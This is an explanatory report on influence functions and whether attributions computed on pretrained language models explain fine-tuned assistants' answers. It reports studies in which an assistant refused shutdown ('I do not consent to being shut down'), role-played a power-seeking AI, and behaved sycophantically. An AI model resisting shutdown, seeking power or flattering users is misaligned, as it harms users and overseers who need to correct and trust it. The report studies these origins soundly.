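# Influence Functions on Pretrained and Fine-Tuned Language Models, and Whether Attribution Carries Over to Deployed Assistants

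## How influence functions work and how an assistant is trained

An AI assistant is a language model trained in several stages, each with its own data and often its own objective. Influence functions are the best-known tool for estimating which training examples made a model behave as it does, but statisticians designed them for a model fitted once to one dataset. Using them to explain why an assistant refuses a harmless request or invents a reference therefore requires extending a one-stage method to a model trained in multiple stages.

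Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour. The direct method is to delete an example, retrain the model and compare the results, but for a large language model each comparison requires a full training run. Influence functions replace the retraining with a derivative. Hampel introduced them in robust statistics in 1974, when statisticians wanted to find single data points with an outsized effect on a result, and Koh and Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied them to language models of up to 52 billion parameters, up from 300 million in the largest earlier case. The notation below is theirs.

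### From a weighted objective to a formula

Take training examples $z_1, \dots, z_N$ and a loss $\mathcal{L}(z, \theta)$, which measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ predicts the example $z$. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$\theta^\star = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{J}(\theta), \qquad \mathcal{J}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(z_i, \theta).$$

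Now give one example, $z_m$, a little extra weight $\epsilon$. A full second copy of the example corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/N$, and deleting the example corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$. The best parameters become a function of the weight, the response function:

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathcal{J}(\theta) + \epsilon\, \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta).$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla \mathcal{J}(\theta^\star(\epsilon)) + \epsilon \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta^\star(\epsilon)) = 0$ for every small $\epsilon$. Differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$, set $\epsilon = 0$, and solve for the derivative of the parameters:

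$$\left.\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -\mathbf{H}^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta^\star).$$

Here $\mathbf{H}$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal{J}$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The inverse Hessian converts the example's gradient into a change in the parameters. This change is larger in directions where the loss curves gently and smaller where it curves sharply, because a large step in a sharply curved direction would worsen the fit to the rest of the data.

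A list of billions of parameter shifts is of little use to anyone, so the last step is to choose a measured quantity $f(\theta)$. For a language model the query usually consists of a prompt and a completion, and $f$ is the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. The chain rule gives the influence of the example on that quantity:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = -\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top\, \mathbf{H}^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta^\star).$$

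Multiplying by $1/N$ gives the predicted change in $f$ from one more copy of the example. A positive score means the extra copy would make the completion more likely.

Other choices of $f$ work too, as long as $f$ has a gradient. One that recurs in work on assistants is based on a probe, which is a direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) that represents a behaviour or concept, such as flattery. $f$ then measures how far the activations point in that direction. A probe can separate an answer's attitude from its topic and wording, which the log-probability of a long answer mixes together, but the attribution can be no better than the probe.

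A one-parameter example illustrates the formula and its error. The data are 1, 2 and 6, and the loss is half the squared distance, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 3, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for the example 6 is $3 - 6 = -3$, so its influence on $\theta$ is 3, and adding a second copy, with $\epsilon = 1/3$, should move $\theta$ by 1. The actual mean of 1, 2, 6 and 6 is 3.75, so $\theta$ moves by 0.75.

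The exact response here is $3\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, where the formula gives $3\epsilon$. The denominator appears because the extra copy adds curvature, which makes $\theta$ move less, while the formula uses only the curvature of the old dataset. When one copy is added to $N$ data points, the prediction is too large by a factor of $1 + 1/N$, which is an error of a third for three points and 0.1% for a thousand. The formula underestimates the effect of deletion. It predicts a move of $-1$ for removing the 6, but the true move, to the mean of 1 and 2, is $-1.5$. Either error is negligible for one document in a pretraining corpus, but it matters when someone removes a large group of examples at once, because the total change in weight is then no longer small.

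### What neural networks break

The derivation requires that the objective have a unique minimum and that training have reached it. In the talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) called uniqueness "a very strong assumption" that modern networks do not meet. A large network usually has many parameter settings with about the same training loss. The loss is flat along the directions that connect them, so the Hessian has eigenvalues of zero and cannot be inverted. There is also no single "retrained model" to predict, because the outcome depends on where training starts.

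Developers also stop training early to save money and avoid overfitting. The gradient of $\mathcal{J}$ is then not zero at the final parameters, so the first step of the derivation fails. The Hessian can also have negative eigenvalues, and the formula predicts a parameter change with the wrong sign along the corresponding eigenvectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that influence functions in their original form perform poorly in practice.

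The usual repair changes the matrix. In place of the Hessian it has the Gauss-Newton matrix $\mathbf{G} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{J}^\top \mathbf{H}_{\hat{y}} \mathbf{J}]$, where $\mathbf{J}$ is the derivative of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters and $\mathbf{H}_{\hat{y}}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to those outputs. This keeps the curvature of the loss and drops the curvature of the network itself. The standard language-model loss is convex in the logits, the raw scores that the network gives to each possible next token, and so $\mathbf{G}$ has no negative eigenvalues. Adding a damping term $\lambda \mathbf{I}$, with $\lambda > 0$, lifts every eigenvalue above zero and makes the matrix invertible. With $\theta^s$ for the parameters at which training happened to stop, the working formula is

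$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = -\nabla f(\theta^s)^\top\, (\mathbf{G} + \lambda \mathbf{I})^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta^s).$$

This could pass for a numerical patch. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the patched formula estimates. They named it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF:

$$\theta^s(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathcal{L}_i}\big(h(\theta, x_i),\, h(\theta^s, x_i)\big) + \epsilon\, \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2.$$

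In the first term, $h(\theta, x_i)$ is the network's output on input $x_i$, and $D$ is the Bregman divergence, the gap between the loss at the new output and a straight-line extrapolation from the old one. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the output has not changed. For the losses in common use, this term amounts to training the network on its own earlier predictions. Minimizing the whole objective therefore changes the loss on one example while keeping the predictions on the training data, and the parameters themselves, close to where they were. At $\epsilon = 0$ the final parameters are a solution by construction, whether or not training had converged. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the damped formula is the exact derivative of the solution with respect to $\epsilon$ at that point. The only approximation is in extrapolating from the derivative to a change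 of finite size.

In the toy model, suppose that training stopped early, at $\theta = 2.5$. Training to the end with a second copy of 6 would take $\theta$ to 3.75, a move of 1.25, but 0.5 of that would have happened without the extra copy because training had not finished. The PBRF leaves out that 0.5. It gives a move of 0.875 without damping and 0.5 with $\lambda = 1$. (The linear formula gives 1.17 and 0.58.) Besides stabilising the arithmetic, the damping constant controls how closely $\theta$ is held to the value where training stopped, and so affects the size of the estimated influence.

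Bae and colleagues also checked how far the PBRF is from real retraining. They trained small networks, deleted one random example at a time, twenty times per network, and compared the formula's predicted change in test loss with the change under retraining and under the PBRF. For a small fully connected network trained on images of handwritten digits, the predictions had a correlation of −0.55 with retraining from scratch, 0.22 with retraining that continued from the finished parameters, and 0.98 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, a convolutional network, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. Twenty deletions per network is a small sample, and these networks are tiny by current standards, but the predictions matched the PBRF better than retraining across the architectures they tried. In a two-layer language model that they stopped after ten epochs, or passes over the data, unfinished training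 was the largest source of mismatch.

They also found that the linear extrapolation degrades sharply as more examples are removed. This matters in practice because people more often suspect a whole batch of data than a single document. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) defines the PBRF for a group by summing its members' losses, and uses the full nonlinear response as the standard for checking estimates.

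An influence score is therefore best read as describing the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model, rather than what a different training history would have produced. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss larger changes, such as the formation of a complex circuit or a global rearrangement of the model's internal representations. They did not test how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena of real interest.

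### Making it affordable

Even the repaired matrix has one row and one column for every parameter, so for a 52-billion-parameter model it is too large to store, let alone invert. Earlier work solved the equation iteratively, often in thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), a compact approximation of $\mathbf{G}$ that they had to fit only once per model. It treats the network's layers as independent, which splits the matrix into one block per layer. Each block is approximated using two much smaller matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. The eigenvectors of these two matrices define a set of directions for the layer's weights, and the "eigenvalue correction" re-estimates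 the curvature along each direction from the data. To apply the inverse, one rotates the query's gradient into those directions, divides each component by its curvature plus $\lambda$, and rotates back. Judged against the PBRF, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the iterative solver and orders of magnitude faster. Grosse and colleagues applied it only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed.

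The other half of the product still takes a lot of compute. The term $\nabla f^\top(\mathbf{G} + \lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}$ needs computing once per query, but every candidate document needs its own gradient, and searching the whole corpus would take as much compute as pretraining did. Grosse and colleagues shared that computation among many queries by storing compressed query gradients in memory, but they still searched only a fraction of the data.

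### The stages of a current assistant

All of this work used pretrained weights, although some of the answers that Grosse and colleagues set out to explain came from a fine-tuned assistant. Grosse said in his talk that fine-tuning is the stage he ultimately wants to understand. He suggested that if a language model began to scheme against its users, the likely cause would be an unintended consequence of the fine-tuning objective.

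*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) shows what the later stages of training involve. It describes a family of fully open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The institute released the data and code for every stage, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved during training. Few developers release comparable materials, and without them outsiders cannot compute most of the attributions discussed in the rest of this report.

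Pretraining comes first and fits the derivation best, because it uses one fixed dataset and one loss. The Olmo team assembled a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. The loss is next-token cross-entropy, which is minus the log-probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next. Even at this stage, though, the model does not converge, which is the situation the damped formula was made for. The schedule covers a single pass over the mix, and the team cut the 32-billion-parameter run short at 5.5 trillion tokens, with the learning rate (the size of each parameter step) still at about a tenth of its peak.

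Mid-training uses the same loss as pretraining but different data. Olmo 3 was trained on another 100 billion tokens, rich in mathematics, code and question answering, with instructions and "thinking traces" (reasoning written out before an answer) deliberately mixed in. These were under two per cent of its training tokens to that point, yet the 7-billion-parameter model's average on the team's mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.5 to 59.8. A further stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens then trained the models to handle long documents. A "pretrained" model today may therefore have been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text before fine-tuning begins.

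The influence formula ignores this ordering. Its objective is an average that weights a document the same whether it appeared in the first week of training or the last. The Olmo team, by contrast, focused on the later data when removing benchmark questions, because earlier research suggests that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. The formula's assumption of a unique optimum also fits this training process poorly. For the larger model, the team ran mid-training twice with different random seeds and averaged the two sets of parameters, and the average outscored both runs on mathematics. An influence function evaluated at such an average describes a point that no single training run reached.

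Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, trains the base model to answer requests. The examples are prompts with desired responses, and the loss is again cross-entropy, commonly computed on the response alone. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the team made two passes over about 2.3 million examples, many with responses generated by other models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The assumption of a unique optimum is weakest at this stage. The SFT examples test only part of what the model can do, so many different parameter settings would fit them about equally well, and the one that training finds depends heavily on the starting point set by pretraining. But the SFT objective contains no pretraining documents, so the influence formula applied to this stage alone can rank SFT examples against each other but takes the base model as given. Scoring a pretraining document requires multi-stage influence,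 which follows the document's effect through the later training.

To save compute and memory, many developers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). They freeze the original weights and train a pair of small matrices whose product is added to each large weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, but a LoRA of rank 16 trains only 131,072 numbers for it, which makes the curvature far easier to handle. The trained weights are still not unique, because multiplying one small matrix by a number and dividing the other by it leaves their product, and therefore the model, unchanged. Gradients in the small matrices alone also cannot reconstruct what a pretraining document contributed, because pretraining acted on the frozen weights.

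Preference training uses a different unit of data, the preference pair, which is a prompt with an accepted and a rejected response. Olmo 3 was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the accepted response relative to the rejected one. In the 200,000 pairs for the reasoning model, the accepted responses came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. Ettinger and colleagues report that further SFT on the accepted responses alone lowered the average benchmark score of a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model from 70.3 to 64.5, while training on the same kind of response paired with weaker ones raised it to 72.9. The improvement came from the contrast between the two responses, so an attribution that scores only the accepted response would get even the direction of the effect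 wrong.

Two of the technical conditions also weaken. The DPO loss is not convex in the logits of the rejected response, which removes the guarantee behind the Gauss-Newton matrix unless one rebuilds the matrix around the margin between the two responses. The team found that stopping training early, before convergence, mattered for good results.

Reinforcement learning departs furthest from the original setting. In classic RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers fit a reward model to human comparisons and then train the language model to score well on it. For Olmo 3, the team relied largely on automatic checks. Programs compare mathematical answers with a reference and run code against test cases, and a second language model grades open-ended chat. The training set has about 105,000 prompts and no responses to imitate. The model generates a group of responses (rollouts)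 for each prompt, and each rollout is weighted by its reward minus the group's average. If one of four rollouts is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, its weight is 0.75 and theirs are −0.25 each. Training then makes the correct rollout's tokens more likely and the others' tokens less likely. When all rollouts in a group get the same reward, their weights are zero and the team drops the group.

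This procedure has no fixed list $z_1, \dots, z_N$ of training examples. The model is trained on text that it wrote itself, so giving an early rollout more weight changes the model, which then writes different rollouts. The influence function holds the dataset constant and misses this effect. The team also left out the common penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so there is less reason to expect that the change stayed small enough for a linear estimate. Training had not converged either. The team extended the run for the larger reasoning model from 750 steps to 2,300 and stopped for lack of computing power while performance was still rising.

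Comparing saved checkpoints helps identify which training stage to examine first. It requires only measuring the same $f$ before and after each stage, with no influence calculation. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 37.0 after SFT, 34.4 after DPO, 47.6 after the first round of reinforcement learning and 68.1 after the extended one. These scores strongly suggest that the last stage mattered most, but they do not establish how much each stage contributed, because the stages interact. In single runs of the 7-billion-parameter model, the average over a set of benchmarks was 70.1 after SFT, 71.9 when reinforcement learning followed directly, and 74.1 when DPO came in between. Earlier training accounts for some of what appears during reinforcement learning, and comparing checkpoints cannot show how much of it comes from the preference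 pairs, the SFT examples or the base model.

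## What an analysis of the pretrained model says about an assistant's answer

In the first large study of influence in language models, Grosse and colleagues (2023) collected responses from an early Anthropic assistant, including some in which it played a hostile AI or objected to being switched off, and searched for the training text that influenced them. But their search and calculations covered only the pretraining stage. How far their findings apply to the assistant depends on how one interprets the mismatch between its responses and an analysis of pretraining alone.

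### The 2023 experiments

The study covered four models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each candidate document was 512 tokens long, roughly a page, and came from the pretraining distribution. For most experiments the team scored at least 10 million of these, or about 5 billion tokens. They estimated that for most queries, scoring even half that number would find as many highly influential sequences as using a keyword search to preselect text that shares words with the query. They still think they probably missed sequences more influential than any they found.

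Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC scores tracked the PBRF better than plain gradient similarity, which leaves out curvature, on several small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model. The two methods also produced different lists of documents. For the query "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", 36 of the top 50 sequences under EK-FAC contained key words from the query, compared with 10 under gradient similarity. The team did not repeat the PBRF comparison on the 52-billion-parameter model, which produced the most interesting results. They also had to simplify the curvature further for that model to fit it in memory.

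In the best-known query, a user tells the assistant that an experiment is over and that the assistant has to be shut down, which requires its consent. The assistant calls this unfortunate news and replies, "I do not consent to being shut down." It adds that it enjoys living and learning and would like to go on for as long as possible.

For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential sequences share short strings of words with this exchange but have little or nothing to do with its meaning. One describes Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had grown used to "existing under their own authority". Another is about an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". The top ten also include a run of spam comments about cannabis oil.

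The list for the 52-billion-parameter model is entirely different. The top sequence is a science-fiction scene in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, counts down to ignition and tells a scientist it is sorry that he cannot stay. A crew member keeps his hand near the cutoff switch and wonders whether Hal is lonely. In the second sequence, a man dying of thirst in a desert watches a snake and waits for the end. The top result of a separate search, limited to keyword matches, was a piece in which the body parts and moods of a chronically ill person argue with one another. Grosse and colleagues see a common theme in these, the wish to go on living when an end is near. Most of the influential sequences at this size were science fiction about AI that behaves like a living thing, often with some desire to preserve itself.

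A translation test supports the idea that the larger models connect texts by more than their wording. The team translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish, then rescored the ten English sequences that had ranked highest for the original against the translations. These sequences had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size, which shared English phrases cannot explain.

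Two other queries came from conversations in which the assistant played a misaligned AI. In one it said its goal was to gain power and resources, and in the other it planned a paperclip factory that would resist attempts to stop production. For both, the most influential training sequences at 52 billion parameters were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the role-playing comes from imitating training text about how such machines behave. If the answers came from real planning, the researchers would have expected to find influential text about complex plans, and they found none. They call this weak evidence, because an ability to plan could draw on many documents with none standing out.

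No single document accounts for much of any answer. An influence score of 1 means that one more copy of a training sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7. For the eight queries whose score distributions the team plotted, including the shutdown query, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. The assistant's ordinary answers also look unlikely to be copied. When the researchers used famous passages such as the Gettysburg Address as queries, the top results always contained the passage itself, so the method can detect plain memorisation, but they found no comparable match for the ordinary answers.

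These examples omit some high-scoring sequences. In some sequences, a handful of tokens account for nearly all the influence, and these sequences often seemed irrelevant to the query. The team usually skipped them when choosing examples, and does not know whether they are errors of the method or real influences.

The scores are also very sensitive to word order. Training sentences had high influence on the invented fact "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" when they gave the office before the name. When the name came first, their influence fell to about what the name alone would produce. Swapping the order of English texts and their Mandarin translations cut the influence by a factor of at least ten. Full training might still enable a model to learn a fact in one order and use it in the other, in ways that these local estimates miss. Someone tracing the source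 of an assistant's claim could overlook documents that state it in the reverse order.

### The gap of stage and the gap of size

A fine-tuned assistant wrote the refusal to shut down. Grosse and colleagues then gave the text to pretrained models and calculated which documents would make those models more likely to produce it. Because the calculations take so much compute, they also used models smaller than the one underlying the assistant. The results therefore come from models that differ from the assistant in both training stage and size.

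For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the assistant's log-probability splits into two parts:

$$\log p_{\text{assistant}}(y \mid x) = \log p_{\text{pretrained}}(y \mid x) + \log \frac{p_{\text{assistant}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{pretrained}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The first term is how likely the answer was before fine-tuning, and the second is the change that fine-tuning made. The study's scores concern only the first term, and they come from a smaller model than the one in the equation. Suppose, for illustration, that the pretrained model gives this answer a probability of 2% and the assistant gives it 60%. Fine-tuning has added $\ln 30$, or about 3.4, to the log-probability. Identifying every document behind the original 2% would not explain this increase. The second term also depends on pretraining, because a document may affect how the pretrained weights respond to fine-tuning examples.

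To illustrate the stage gap, suppose two assistants are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, one to object to being shut down and the other to accept it. With the text of the objection as the query, influence scores computed on the pretrained model are identical for both assistants because the calculation doesn't include fine-tuning, so the scores cannot explain why the assistants differ.

The size gap matters because the influential documents change so much with scale. Grosse and colleagues say they are not sure how far their conclusions apply to the full-sized model. Given the trend across their four models, it is reasonable to expect that a larger model's influential documents would share themes rather than wording with the answer, but the same documents might not rank highest.

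They are clear about how to read the results. Their experiments show which sequences help to make a response part of the model's "initial repertoire" for fine-tuning, and do not explain why the finished assistant gave one response rather than another. On that reading, the shutdown results support these conclusions:

- Fiction about lifelike machines and stories of survival make the refusal more likely in a 52-billion-parameter model before any fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data need not have contained a machine pleading for its life.
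- The refusal draws on many documents that each contribute a little. Deleting the Hal scene alone would barely change its probability in the pretrained model.
- The assistant probably did not copy the refusal from a passage in its pretraining data.

Several claims that people might be tempted to make go further than the evidence:

- "The assistant refused because of science fiction." Fine-tuning may have made the refusal far more likely, or less likely, than it was before, and the study did not measure which.
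- "Without those stories, the assistant would have consented." Removing a whole genre is a large change to the data, for which a first-order estimate is unreliable, and the new model would still have to go through fine-tuning.
- "The fine-tuning examples had nothing to do with it." Nobody scored them.
- "The assistant wants to survive", or "it was only acting". Imitation is the simpler explanation of the rankings, but Grosse and colleagues could not rule out the alternative even for the pretrained model.
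- "Today's assistants would give this answer for the same reason." These were research models, distinct from those behind Anthropic's commercial assistant, Claude.

Even for the pretrained model, explaining why it would refuse rather than agree requires comparing each document's influence on the two answers, for example by subtracting its influence on agreement from its influence on refusal. A story about switching off a computer might make both answers more likely because both are about shutting down a machine. The published ranking uses only the influence on the refusal, so a document could rank highly because it shares the answer's subject rather than its attitude.

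### Taking the query from the fine-tuned model

A later study, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024), removed the size gap and narrowed the stage gap. It used both the base and SFT versions of two models from Cohere's Command R series, with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

| | Grosse and colleagues, assistant queries | Ruis and colleagues |
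|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the answer | Fine-tuned assistant, larger than 52 billion parameters | SFT model, 7 or 35 billion |
| Model that supplied the answer's gradient | Pretrained, 810 million to 52 billion | The same SFT model |
| Model that supplied the curvature and the documents' gradients | The same pretrained model | Base version of the same size |
| Data searched | Pretraining only | Pretraining only |

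Ruis and colleagues chose the fine-tuned versions to write the answers because those versions follow instructions much better. Combining gradients from the base and fine-tuned weights requires an assumption, which they describe as setting the EK-FAC for the fine-tuning phase to the identity. In effect, they assume that a document shifts the fine-tuned weights by the same amount as it shifts the base model's weights, so fine-tuning neither magnifies nor cancels the document's effect.

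They left the supervised fine-tuning examples out of the search. They justify this by saying that fine-tuning aims to make models more aligned and easier to instruct, and by citing earlier research that found it mainly enhances capabilities a model already has. They list the omission as a limitation and suggest applying the same method to the fine-tuning data in future.

This defence is fair for the simple mathematics and factual recall questions they studied, but it would be poor for the shutdown answer, because developers use fine-tuning to change things like an assistant's attitude to being switched off. The SFT checkpoint also isn't the finished assistant, because Cohere trained the 35-billion-parameter model further before releasing it.

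The experiment ranked 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for 80 questions per model. Half of the questions were factual, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The other half required a short calculation: two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation.

Documents that helped with one calculation question tended to help with others of the same type, even though the numbers were different. This correlation was mostly absent for factual questions and for control questions that looked like the calculations but required no reasoning.

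Ruis and colleagues also checked whether the 500 most influential documents for each question contained its answer. They found the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the calculations, they found it twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. Yet they found worked steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions elsewhere in the sample, in documents that had not ranked near the top.

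Text showing how to do the calculation did rank highly. Documents that give the slope formula, in mathematical notation or as code, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. The researchers conclude that the models learn a procedure from pretraining and apply it to new numbers, rather than retrieving answers. They concede that the sample might have missed rare, highly influential documents that contain the answers, but they think this unlikely for such simple calculations.

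That conclusion concerns what pretraining contributed. The researchers note that some of the correlation between questions seems to come from how the answers lay out their steps. SFT examples could plausibly have taught that layout, and the study scored none of them. The one retraining check supports the method on fine-tuning data. In a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the fine-tuning examples that ranked highest by influence lowered accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random. The pretraining rankings had no equivalent test.

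### Do the scores find the right pretraining data?

Both studies rely on people reading the top documents and recognising something relevant in them. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influential pretraining examples have the property that a query depends on. They chose properties that they could filter out of a corpus, then trained two GPT-2-type models, one on the whole corpus and one on only the sentences without the property. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, which is good evidence that the removed sentences had taught the first model the property. Then they ranked at least 5 million training sentences by influence and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

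Four of the properties were grammatical. For example, reflexive pronouns have to agree with the subject, as in "The boy hurt himself" rather than "The boy hurt herself". Another concerned words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation. The team also tested facts that link two names, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The largest models trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

Filtering worked well for most of the grammar. The largest model handled words like "anymore" correctly in 86% of test pairs, compared with 54% for its filtered counterpart, where guessing gives 50%. Facts were harder to isolate. The team took facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in Wikipedia and removed the sentences that mentioned both, along with many that mentioned only one. Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, partly because removing a name can help the model with other questions,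 where it might otherwise have wrongly chosen that name. Only 261 facts from Wikipedia and 52 from the other corpus met the requirement that the full model had learned them and the filtered one had not.

The ranking used the kind of subtraction described above, influence on the correct sentence minus influence on the incorrect one. On average the scores favoured sentences with the target property for most combinations of property, method and amount of training data. The top-ten lists were much less even. For the largest models and the best method in each case, the share of the top ten with the property was:

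- 86% for "there are" sentences with quantifiers ("There are few cars");
- up to 51% for words like "anymore" and for a rule about the structure of questions;
- 30% for reflexive pronouns;
- 35% for facts in the mixed corpus and 26% for facts in Wikipedia.

BM25, a standard keyword search that uses no gradients, found reflexive pronouns perfectly and matched the best influence method on the question rule, but did worse on the rest. The subtraction puts BM25 at a disadvantage on facts, because the two sentences differ only in the answer. It improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone. K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction, was the most consistent influence method. Gradient similarity was the weakest throughout.

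Many of the apparent misses were related to the query. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn to match "himself" with "boy". For Wikipedia facts, 66% of the top-ten sentences under K-FAC mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. Others were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence.

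Some of these indirect examples may be real influences. The experiment cannot settle that, because the team retrained without the whole class of sentences that had the property, rather than without the particular sentences that scored highest. At a precision of 30%, the other 70% of top results are therefore not necessarily errors, but a reader who assumes that a top result contains a direct example of the behaviour will often be wrong.

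These models were small and each was trained with a single random seed, so the results may not carry over to a model with 52 billion parameters. But the test was easier in one respect than interpreting the shutdown results, because a parser can identify a reflexive pronoun, whereas Grosse and colleagues described the theme of self-preservation after reading the documents. They asked crowdworkers to review the top sequences for seven queries. The workers found most of the sequences relevant, but they saw each one alongside its query, which makes a connection easier to find. The team did not train a model without stories about self-preservation to see whether the refusal became less likely.

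The shutdown ranking is also limited because it doesn't compare refusing with consenting. For reflexive pronouns and words like "anymore", Sindlinger and colleagues found that ranking by influence on the correct sentence was not enough to recover the property, and that they had to subtract the influence on the incorrect one. Without a similar subtraction, the Hal scene may have come first in the shutdown ranking because it is a conversation with a computer near a cutoff switch, whether or not it makes refusal more likely than consent.

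## Attributing behaviour to supervised fine-tuning examples

Influence functions fit supervised fine-tuning better than any other later training stage. Like pretraining, it uses a fixed set of examples and a cross-entropy loss, and the set is usually small enough to score every example. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 50,000 conversations and finds that the assistant is sycophantic, meaning it flatters users and agrees with them when they are wrong. An influence analysis ranks the conversations by how much each contributed to the sycophancy.

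### The procedure

The developer first chooses a checkpoint. The last one is the obvious choice because it is the model whose behaviour needs explaining, and the damped influence formula applies wherever training stopped. But an example's gradient shrinks as the model learns it. With cross-entropy, the gradient at the logits is the model's predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the actual next token. An example that the model now predicts with near certainty therefore scores near zero, even if it changed the model a lot earlier in training. Adding up scores from several checkpoints recovers such examples, but requires computing a gradient for every example at every checkpoint. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) uses only the last checkpoint, taken after a single pass over the data, so the model had less chance to memorise examples.

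The developer also has to choose which parameters to include in the influence calculation. If the whole model was trained, any weight may carry part of the effect, but leaving out some layers saves memory. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) found that the self-attention layers gave results similar to the multilayer perceptron layers while needing much less memory. Using only every fifth or sixth layer gave scores that correlated above 0.9 with those from the full set in most settings, but only 0.6 to 0.7 on two datasets. If the developer used LoRA, the small added matrices are the natural choice because fine-tuning changed nothing else. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) reports that at least one fast approximation becomes more accurate as the number of parameters falls, which makes it suitable for LoRA.

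The developer then fits the curvature matrix on the fine-tuning data. Fitting it on pretraining text would instead estimate the effect of adjustments that leave the model's predictions on pretraining text unchanged. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) notes that, for the cross-entropy loss, the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Fisher information matrix under the model's own output distribution. In practice, the developer samples next tokens from the model instead of using those in the dataset, and averages the outer products of their gradients. Kowal and colleagues did this with EK-FAC on 5,000 examples.

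Kowal and colleagues fixed the damping constant $\lambda$ at 0.001. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead sets $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$ for $K$ training steps at learning rate $\eta$, so a short run with small steps gets heavy damping. This makes sense because such a run cannot have moved the parameters far in directions where the loss curves gently.

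Defining the query takes the most thought. The simplest $f$ is the log-probability of one sycophantic response. Paulo and colleagues instead sampled ten responses to each of 44 questions and had a second language model score them. With $s_j$ for how badly the judge rates response $y_j$ to the question $x$, and $\bar{s}$ for the average over the ten responses, their query amounts to

$$f(\theta) = \sum_{j} (s_j - \bar{s})\, \log p_\theta(y_j \mid x),$$

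added up over the questions. If one response scores 7 and another 1, the average is 4 and the weights are +3 and −3. An example that makes both responses more likely, perhaps because it teaches the model to write fluent advice, then has little effect on $f$. An example that favours the bad response over the good one has a large effect. This is the subtraction that the shutdown ranking lacked, extended to many responses at once.

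Scoring needs one gradient per training example, computed with the same loss as in training. If that loss excluded the user's prompt tokens, they are excluded here too. The developer can compress and store these gradients, as *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) does, so that investigating further behaviours needs no new pass over the data.

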